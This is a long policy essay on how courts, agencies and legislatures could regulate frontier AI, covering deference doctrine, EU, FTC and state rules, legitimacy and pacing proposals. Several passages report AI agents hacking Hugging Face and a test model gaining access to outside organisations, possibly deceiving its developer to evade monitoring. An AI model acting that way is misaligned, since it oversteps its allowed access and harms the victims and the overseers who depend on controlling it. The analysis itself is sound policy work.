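Fuller thought courts could cope with the unforeseen complications of polycentric problems if they revised their precedents as new disputes revealed them. That works for car accidents, defective products and perhaps chatbots, because the cases keep coming, but it cannot work for a catastrophe that happens once.

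## Expert regulators and how courts review them

Experts can answer only some of the questions an AI regulator would face, and American judges now defer less to agencies on the extent of their powers.

### Eight billion mice

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, wrote in 1972 that science cannot answer some of the questions people bring to it, which he called trans-scientific. One was whether a very small dose of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. This is a factual question, but Weinberg calculated that a convincing experiment would need about eight billion mice. Another was the chance of a very rare reactor accident, which engineers could measure directly only by running about 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. He also counted questions of value as trans-scientific, because they concern what is worth having rather than what is true.

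Suppose a regulator has to decide whether a company may release a model that is trained to refuse requests for help with biological weapons. The regulator can measure how often the refusals fail. If testers make *n* independent attempts to get past them and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so 3,000 unsuccessful attempts would put it below about 1 in 1,000. But the result holds only for the kinds of attempt the testers thought of, and only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

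If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and people make 5,000 such requests a day, five get through each day, or about 1,800 a year. Whether one of them will lead to an epidemic is a factual question, but no experiment can settle it, for the same reason that nobody could run Weinberg's reactors. How much of that risk the public should accept in return for the model's benefits is a question of value, which better tests would not answer.

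### One in a billion and one in a thousand

Older regulators have faced the same kind of choice. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets American workplace safety rules, cut the limit for benzene in the air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, but most of the evidence came from much higher exposures. OSHA assumed that no amount of a cancer-causing chemical is safe and chose the lowest level it thought industry could achieve.

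The Supreme Court struck down the limit by five votes to four in 1980, in the Benzene case. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the five, held that OSHA first had to find that workers faced a significant risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant.

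Those two figures differ by a factor of a million. Stevens left OSHA to choose a point between them and accepted that the choice would rest largely on policy. OSHA has since treated a risk of 1 in 1,000 over a working lifetime as significant. In 1987 it adopted the same benzene limit again, so the ruling delayed the limit by nine years but made the agency estimate the risk. Justice William Rehnquist, who cast the fifth vote, thought Congress itself should have made the choice between lives and money.

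The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its own numerical safety goals in 1986. Under one goal, an average person living near a nuclear plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents. Americans then had roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal came to about 1 in 2 million. The commission set a matching 0.1% goal for cancer deaths. It used the goals to judge its own rules and did not make them binding on individual plants, so a neighbour could not sue a plant for missing them.

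A regulator could easily copy the nuclear goal for AI, but it would have no way of checking whether a company met it. The goal would limit the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone to 1 in 2 million. The 5% chance of extinction this century from the expert survey that Bliss cites is about 1 in 1,500 a year if spread evenly, which is more than a thousand times the nuclear goal. The commission could estimate reactor risk by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators, but nobody has comparable figures for AI.

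### How far judges trust an agency's science

Judges usually give agencies the most freedom on predictions that nobody can test. In *Baltimore Gas v. NRDC* (1983), environmentalists challenged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's decision to have its licensing boards assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would not significantly harm the environment. The commission admitted that this was uncertain. All eight justices who took part upheld the decision, and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a court reviewing predictions "at the frontiers of science" must generally be "at its most deferential". More than forty years later, the United States still has no permanent store for waste from commercial reactors, so the prediction remains untested.

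An agency can abuse that freedom by presenting a value choice as a scientific finding. The law professor Wendy Wagner named this the "science charade" in 1995. For example, an AI regulator might announce that its scientists had found a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 to be safe, when they had only measured the rate and someone else had decided it was low enough. A judge who noticed could still uphold the decision, but would expect the agency to defend it as a policy choice.

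Courts' deference to agencies has limits. Weeks after *Baltimore Gas*, the Supreme Court threw out the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. Officials had repealed the rule because they doubted that the seat belts would work, and the Court rejected the repeal because they had never explained why they did not simply require airbags. An agency must look at the relevant evidence and give reasons that fit it. The same test would apply to a regulator that dropped an AI safety rule.

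### Big powers need clear words

Courts still defer to agencies on scientific facts, but they have become much stricter about whether an agency has the power it claims. In 2011 the Supreme Court told the states suing power companies that Congress had left carbon emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency. In 2015 the agency issued a plan that would have moved the country's electricity generation away from coal. The Court blocked the plan before any lower court had ruled on its legality. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) it held, by six votes to three, that the Clean Air Act did not authorise the plan.

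The majority relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency claiming a power of great economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress, not just a plausible reading of vague words. The majority was also suspicious because the agency had found this power in a little-used part of an old statute and Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a similar scheme.

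In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court changed how judges resolve smaller disputes over what a statute means. Since 1984, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, much as Vermeule recommends. The Court overruled that approach and told judges to decide the meaning themselves. Congress can still deliberately leave a choice to an agency, for example by telling it to set "appropriate" limits. The judge then checks only that the agency stayed within the bounds Congress set and acted reasonably.

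### A regulator the President can fire

The third change gives the president more control over independent regulators. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, although a statute allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the restriction was unconstitutional. It overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected the heads of independent agencies from being fired without cause.

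Chief Justice Roberts argued that voters need to know whom to blame when officials use power badly. He also argued that insulating an agency from the President does not lead to "a promised land of technocratic governance", because the agency often ends up answering to Congress instead. Justice Sotomayor's dissent warned that the ruling would probably give the President control of dozens of commissions, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Presidents could then use such agencies to punish their enemies and do favours for their friends.

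Both arguments have merit for AI, but they apply to different parts of a regulator's work. Voters should be able to hold someone accountable for deciding how much risk the public bears, so there is a good case for putting that decision under an elected president. Measuring how often a safeguard fails is not that kind of decision, and an official who could be fired over an unwelcome measurement has a reason to avoid making it.

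In the ruling, Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help it with its own functions, and he cited an earlier case that distinguished investigating and informing from the power to take people to court. Congress could therefore probably create a testing body whose head the President could not fire, as long as the body only examined models and reported its findings. A body that granted licences or sued developers would have to answer to the President.

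### A licensing rule under two statutes

Suppose the FTC announces that it will require a licence to train any model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and that it will refuse one if more than 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests get through the model's safeguards. The agency relies on its power to prevent "unfair or deceptive" practices, which goes back to 1914 and 1938, and a developer sues.

The developer would probably win without the judge considering whether 1 in 1,000 is the right limit. A licensing system for one of the country's most valuable industries is a major question on almost any view, so the FTC would need clear authorisation from Congress. Congress has not created such a system, and Roberts has called the idea of unfair or deceptive practices "startlingly abstract", which is far from clear authorisation. The FTC would also struggle under *Loper Bright*. A 1994 law defines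 an unfair practice as one that causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh, but a model still in training has no consumers.

Suppose instead that Congress passes a law requiring a licence above 10^26 operations and telling a new agency to refuse one if the model poses an "unreasonable risk" of mass death. The agency adopts the same limit of 1 in 1,000. Its testers make 3,000 attempts on a company's model and 12 succeed. The agency refuses the licence because that rate is four times the limit. The company can no longer raise the major questions objection, so it has to challenge the decision itself.

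| The company's objection | What kind of dispute it is | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The testers' attempts were unrealistic | Technical judgement | The judge defers to the agency |
| The agency ignored a filter the company added after the test | Whether the agency considered the evidence | The agency has to decide again |
| A limit of 1 in 1,000 is too strict | A value choice that Congress left to the agency | The judge upholds the limit if the agency gave good reasons |
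| The law does not cover improvements to an existing model | What the statute means | The judge decides without deferring |
| The agency refused because the company had criticised the President | Motive | The judge cancels the refusal if the company proves it |

The agency would win most of these disputes because Congress itself had decided that somebody should be able to stop a training run. Congress could also put the 1 in 1,000 figure in the statute, which would satisfy Rehnquist, but it would then have to pass a new law whenever testing methods changed.

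The agency might still need a jury to punish a company that trained a model without a licence. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not fine people for fraud in its own tribunal, because the defendants had a right to a jury trial. The agency would argue that its fines are different because unlicensed training, unlike fraud, is not a wrong that juries have traditionally heard.

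### What today's regulators can compel

Several American bodies have limited powers over frontier developers, and the European Union has broader ones.

| Regulator or scheme | What it can compel | What a court can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Documents, access to models, safety measures, withdrawal from the EU market | Cancel, reduce or increase a fine |
| Federal Trade Commission | Documents and testimony | Order a company to comply, then forbid unfair or deceptive practices |
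| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Impose penalties when the attorney general sues |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Impose penalties when the attorney general sues |
| Government testing institutes | Nothing | Nothing, unless a separate law or order requires testing |
| White House Accord | Nothing | Punish false claims about compliance under other laws |

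The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. The Commission says the office prefers to start with technical discussions and uses its formal powers when those fail. A company under scrutiny can offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding instead of ordering its own measures (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

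*Article 101*, as published online by the European Commission, caps the fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. The same maximum applies to a company that ignores an information request or answers it misleadingly. The Commission must let a company respond to its preliminary findings before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can then raise or lower the fine. An American court reviewing an agency's decision would more often uphold it or send it back to the agency.

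The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies. It later questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic about a model that had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. The office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), although the Commission says only that it is still assessing the replies.

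Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). It exempts research, and both companies were testing their models. The Commission's best answer is probably Article 55, which requires the makers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce systemic risks from developing as well as selling them. The Commission has asked whether the break-ins affected European organisations, which matters because that duty concerns risks to the EU. The Commission's case looks stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, than for the unreleased model that did most of the damage.

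The office may also be too small for the job. Christoph cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030 and points out that few independent experts are qualified to evaluate the most advanced ones.

The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic became public on September 30 (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). Two weeks later, the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. Each is more than 50 pages and asks about security incidents, safeguards and marketing, and the FTC plans to make executives testify, according to *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

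If a company refuses an FTC demand for information, the agency has to ask a federal judge to enforce it. Judges usually do so if the agency is investigating something within its powers and the request is relevant and not unreasonably broad. The judge does not have to decide whether the company broke the law, so these demands are a fairly quick way to find out what it knew.

The FTC could then sue. It has a precedent from 2015, when a federal appeals court let it treat the Wyndham hotel chain's poor security as an unfair practice after hackers had broken into the company's computers three times in 2008 and 2009. A developer whose own agents did the hacking would seem easier to blame, but the FTC would still have to show substantial injury to consumers, such as Hugging Face's users.

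Any order would have to be specific about what the company must do. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to have a "reasonable" security programme, because the company could not tell what it had to do. An order to develop AI "safely" would have the same defect, but an order requiring OpenAI to monitor its agents during every hacking test would not. For a first offence the FTC can usually get only an order, and it can seek a fine if the company later breaks it.

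President Trump can now fire the commissioners who decide whether to sue, and the inquiry became public the day after OpenAI and Anthropic signed his voluntary safety accord. Until June, the law would have made it much harder for him to interfere, though none of this proves that he would.

California's SB 53, the 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and employees can sue if a company punishes them for reporting a danger. Other members of the public cannot sue under the law.

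SB 53 leaves the value choice to the company, because each developer writes the framework that the state then holds it to. A company that set a loose limit and met it would comply.

The reporting rules also have gaps. A developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, but the July break-in physically hurt nobody. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI and the state could argue for a long time about whether the July agents' behavior met that test.

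New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office inside the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban before signing, and the final law is close to California's. New York's elected officials considered deciding how much risk is acceptable and chose not to, at least for now. Federal law could override both states' laws.

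Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation have skilled staff who test models before release, but only if developers agree to give them access. The US executive order of June 2026 did not change this. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* explains that the order invites companies to let the government examine their models for 30 days before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, and PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump delayed signing it after the industry objected.

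The institutes are better placed to measure than to decide what is acceptable, which makes them well suited to helping courts. A judge who ordered a company to have a model tested could name one of them as the tester without giving it any power to decide the outcome.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the voluntary White House Accord with President Trump on September 29, promising internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president presented it as a way to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

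The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published the commitments listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

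A judge could not enforce the Accord by ordering a company to hire an auditor, because the Accord is not a law and probably not a contract. But if a company publicly claimed to have hired an auditor when it had not, the FTC or a state attorney general could bring a deception case. The FTC has used that theory for years against companies that broke their own privacy policies. The theory would not help much against a company that hired an auditor and ignored the findings, because that would break none of the December commitments.

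The Accord could also affect negligence cases. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners did not supply them. A company can therefore follow industry custom and still be negligent. But custom is good evidence of what is practical, and a company that refused outside testing would find it harder to call such testing unreasonable after six competitors had agreed to hire auditors.

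Enron's collapse suggests why the choice of AI auditor will matter. The energy company failed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from it. Congress responded the next year by creating a board to inspect and discipline auditors. AI auditors have no such board, and the companies they examine will hire them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the government is considering giving the Accord legal force, which would allow it to require independent auditors and a date for their reports.

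## Who can legitimately authorise dangerous AI

An auditor can report how dangerous a model is, but the report gives nobody the right to expose other people to that danger. Austria faced this problem in 1978, when electricity companies had built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf that its engineers considered safe. The government held a referendum on whether to switch it on. Voters said no by about 30,000 votes out of more than three million, and the plant never opened.

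Deployment legitimacy is the AI equivalent of what the Austrian companies lacked. A developer has it when someone entitled to decide for the people exposed to a risk has approved that risk through a procedure those people could influence. It differs from safety, which depends on how likely and how bad the harm would be, and from legality, which depends on whether an existing rule forbids the conduct.

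A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. No American law required OpenAI to get permission before training the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so the training could be lawful without the public having any say in it.

A government that restricts AI can also lack proper authority. The Trump administration's export controls kept Anthropic's best models off the market in June 2026, for twenty days according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Voters had elected the president, but Congress had never voted on using the controls this way. An old statute can make an official's action lawful even if the legislators who passed it never considered the question. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls the habit of governing new technology with laws made for other purposes "regulatory debt" and argues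 that Congress should create a new expert agency.

### The argument for a vote

The leading developers partly concede that the decision is not theirs, though Anthropic and OpenAI still make it themselves. Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that society "must have a say" in how people use the technology. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders say society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

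A catastrophe would affect people who have never used the product and cannot opt out of the risk. The argument for leaving the decision to a legislature is that whoever accepts or refuses that risk on behalf of all of them should answer to them. Company directors answer mainly to shareholders, while judges answer to the law and hear only the parties to a case. A legislature is the one existing body that the public chooses, and can replace, to make general rules.

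Philosophers disagree about why anyone should have to answer to the people affected. John Locke based a government's authority on consent and argued that people consent tacitly by living in a country. David Hume compared this to saying that a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by staying, though he would drown if he left. Hume's objection applies even more strongly to AI developers, because people can sometimes escape a government by emigrating, but they can't escape the risks of dangerous AI that way.

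In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate when people would act better on their own reasons by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. An AI company could claim to meet that test, since its researchers understand the models better than voters do. But David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better does not give someone authority over others. A doctor may be right about an operation and still need the patient's consent. Voters may also disagree with researchers about how much danger is worth accepting for faster medical progress, a question on which researchers have no special expertise. Thomas Christiano defends democracy on the ground that, when people's interests and judgements conflict, giving each an equal say is a way of publicly treating them as equals.

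Theories about who may command arguably do not apply to a company training a model, because it gives no orders. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who writes about AI, avoids this objection by looking at power instead. He asks what people use power for, how they exercise it, and whether they are the right people to hold it. A developer with good aims and careful procedures could meet the first two standards and fail the third.

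Robert Nozick, a libertarian who distrusted majority rule, argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people could often impose a risk on others without asking, provided they compensated them. That covers most chatbot injuries, for which courts can award damages. Nobody could compensate the victims of human extinction, so imposing a catastrophic risk requires permission in advance.

### Drivers, foreigners and people not yet born

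People routinely impose risks on each other without a vote. American drivers kill roughly 7,000 pedestrians a year, about 1 in 50,000 of the population, and drivers don't ask pedestrians for permission. If every risk needed separate approval, people couldn't do ordinary things like cook with gas.

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly qualifies because most pedestrians also travel by car or buy goods that came by lorry, and legislatures require licences, speed limits and usually insurance. Legislatures approved driving in general rather than each trip. A statute could similarly set the conditions under which a developer may train a frontier AI model, without the legislature voting on each model.

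Frontier AI currently meets Hansson's test less well. Nearly everyone might benefit if it led to a new medicine, but only a handful of companies decide how much danger to create in return, and the people exposed to that danger have no say in the conditions.

People in other countries are a bigger problem for the argument. Congress answers to about 4% of the world's population, so its approval would do little to give the other 96% a say. Some democratic theorists, including Robert Goodin, argue that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Applied strictly, that principle would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. Foreign governments could keep a model out of their own markets, but that would not protect their citizens from a catastrophe that began in California. Approval by Congress would therefore be incomplete authorisation, but still better than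 approval by a company's board.

Future people cannot vote, and their position gives legislators a reason to be more careful about permitting a training run than about refusing one. A parliament can reverse a refusal the next year but cannot undo a fatal run. This reason is weaker if refusal also does lasting damage, for example by letting a dictatorship build the technology first, which is one of Amodei's reasons for opposing a pause.

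Delaying AI could also cause deaths. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and that a vote postponed this by a month. About 500,000 more people would die. With eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 16,000. Someone who puts the danger at several percent will easily believe that a month could do this. But if legislators spent the month arguing and nobody made the models safer, the delay would cause those deaths without saving anyone.

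Legislatures are slow. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the same essay called for mandatory testing. A legislature can address the problem of speed by authorising an agency once and letting it decide about particular models.

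### What a legislature's silence means

People may usually do what the law does not prohibit, so a developer might point out that Congress has had years to forbid frontier training and has not done so. But a legislature can also decide in advance whether official silence permits an activity, and Congress has chosen differently for different products. A company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Under the chemicals law of 1976, by contrast, a company that had notified the government of a new chemical could generally start making it if officials did nothing for 90 days. Congress reversed that in 2016 and required officials to reach a finding on each new chemical.

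No legislature in the United States has required AI developers to get approval before training, so training is allowed by default. Illinois, like California and New York, has passed a frontier AI law that deals with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Opinion polls are some evidence that the public has not tacitly agreed. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence, 64% wanted no superhuman AI until developers could show it was safe, or none ever, while 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute's wording may have favoured its cause, but an AP-NORC poll in October 2026 also found that most adults think AI is developing too fast. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, told Newsweek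 that voters in the November midterms had signalled that they were "unhappy about AI" (Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

A poll cannot authorise or forbid anything. Respondents do not have to say which medical advances they would give up, and nobody can remove them from office if they choose badly.

Congress may soon end its silence on AI. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader has promised comprehensive AI legislation. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto anything Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A veto would at least come from an elected official whom voters could blame.

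### Musk's missed deadline

Courts have no general way to decide whether a developer has the public's permission, but they sometimes address part of that question through another area of law, such as charity law.

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. In 2024 he sued the company in federal court, alleging that Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, had broken promises to run it as a charity for humanity's benefit. By then Musk owned a competing AI company. *Musk v. OpenAI* concerned whether those promises were legally binding and whether the defendants had broken them.

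Musk's case against OpenAI ended in May 2026 because of a legal time limit. Plaintiffs have a fixed number of years to sue, usually counted from when they knew or should have known about the wrong. The outcome therefore depended on what Musk knew about OpenAI's plans and when he knew it, and it did not settle whether the company had betrayed its mission.

Even if Musk had won his lawsuit against OpenAI, the public would not have authorised anything. The judge could have held OpenAI to a purpose that a few founders wrote in 2015. That purpose was to benefit humanity, but the public had no part in choosing it. Members of the public usually cannot sue to enforce a charity's purposes either, because that is the state attorney general's job.

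When OpenAI reorganised its business in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change on certain conditions, one of which let a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit halt the release of a model. This comes fairly close to a publicly imposed veto. But the committee belongs to OpenAI's own nonprofit, and the officials had leverage only because the company began as a charity, so they could not have demanded the same of Google.

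### Subscribers against a slowdown

The second case concerns who may slow AI down. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to coordinate on a slower pace, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the rivals agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, which reduced the value of the subscriptions. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

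The plaintiffs first have to prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a case against telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories, because similar behaviour does not by itself suggest a deal. Four executives praising the same idea on the same day could be acting independently. But Altman's response may help the plaintiffs. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, and Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin the work.

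If there was an agreement, the companies would probably say it protected the public. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) makes that a poor defence. The engineers' society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court answered that this was an argument to make to Congress, since antitrust judges may not ask whether competition is a good idea. A shared method for testing models would be much easier to defend than a shared timetable for releasing them, because common testing need not restrict what anyone sells.

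The court can decide whether rivals made an unlawful deal, but not whether AI should advance more slowly. It would count the value subscribers lost and ignore any safety the slowdown brought to people without a subscription. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, attacks "private self-serving agreements" and says that AI could kill everyone if companies control safety through them. His position on who should decide is very close to the argument for legislative authorisation, although his clients complain that AI may improve too slowly.

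### Proposals and their vetoes

In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI down if they chose to, but the letter did not give anyone a veto. The request is modest but necessary, because a law that officials cannot enforce would not stop a training run.

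Amodei's September plan had three steps. Each company would admit outside evaluators with access much like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on standards and speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this plan into an outline for legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model when training or internal use began, submit to testing by agencies or licensed testers, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also impose a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself and moderate the rate of progress across the industry.

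This outline gives the government the strongest veto of any of the proposals. The government could block a commercial release or an internal training run that posed an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process meant to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. Power over internal use matters because the model mainly responsible for the July break-in had never gone on sale. The speed limit might be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself.

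An agency would need a definition of self-improvement to enforce that wait. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who is wary of new regulation, asks whether it would count as self-improvement if a company used a coding agent to improve its training software, or if the agent ran experiments and chose the best results. Lorica also asks who would decide that a model was safe enough for such work. If Congress left both questions to the agency without guidance, Congress would have authorised very little.

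OpenAI's November 30 proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, leaves more to the companies. Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They praise competition because it "helps prevent a concentration of power", but a limit that rivals set together would give a few companies considerable power over everyone else's technology. It would also invite another antitrust suit unless a government adopted it.

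OpenAI suggests perplexity as a yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is calculated by multiplying together the probabilities the model gave to each of the *n* words that actually came next, taking the *n*th root, and dividing 1 by the result. If four successive words had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, the perplexity would be the fourth root of 1,024, about 5.7, so the model was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely words. A lower score means better prediction. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores even though they show competitors where it stands.

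Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's figures on the same scale. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one in which each company adopts common limits individually, so each would hold a veto only over itself. He considers the measure excellent for research but flawed as a limit because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. It is also easy to game, and capping it would push companies to do more of the training it does not count.

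Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress a cap would miss. Among publicly downloadable models with similar perplexity, scores on a general index of ability still rose 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall. If the same held for the leading private models, which is uncertain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress.

The choice of measure also affects which companies bear the burden. A company with strong reinforcement learning would lose less from a cap on perplexity than a rival that relied on larger initial training runs. Experts should compare the measures, but when each expert's employer stands to gain or lose from the choice, someone else has to make it.

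American and Chinese officials are discussing a different kind of control. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps in September towards an incident hotline with China. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed, but gave no details. A treaty could include many of the people Congress does not represent, but its authority over Chinese citizens would come from a government they cannot vote out.

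| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Main thing left open |
|---|---|---|
| July employee letter | Nobody yet | Who would use the tools |
| Amodei's outline for legislation | A government agency | How much risk is unacceptable |
| OpenAI's evolving limits | The developers that agree to them | The first limit, the checker and the penalty |
| Pachocki's common limits, as Kaplan describes them | Each developer, for its own models | How to count reinforcement learning |
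| US–China talks | Each government, for its own companies | Almost all the terms |

Only Amodei's outline would give a veto to a body that answers to the public, and Congress would have to pass it first. The White House Accord, which Amodei cites as a step in the same direction, is voluntary.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, applied the term to Amodei's November plan. Critics on the left distrust AI companies for similar reasons. The subtitle of *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) calls Trump "a fool" for thinking no regulation is needed, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

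*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to the September essay, makes the most detailed case. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but points out that the proposals, which would have the government require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, all benefit the company. He worries most about the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that the government requires those supervisors to be there. He expects that an evaluator who works in Anthropic's offices, with the same skills as its staff and a fifth of their pay, will eventually apply for a job there.

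Compliance costs could also protect the largest companies. If evaluators and testing cost $50 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $500 million would spend 10%. A smaller company might reasonably suspect that the rules were meant to protect its larger competitors.

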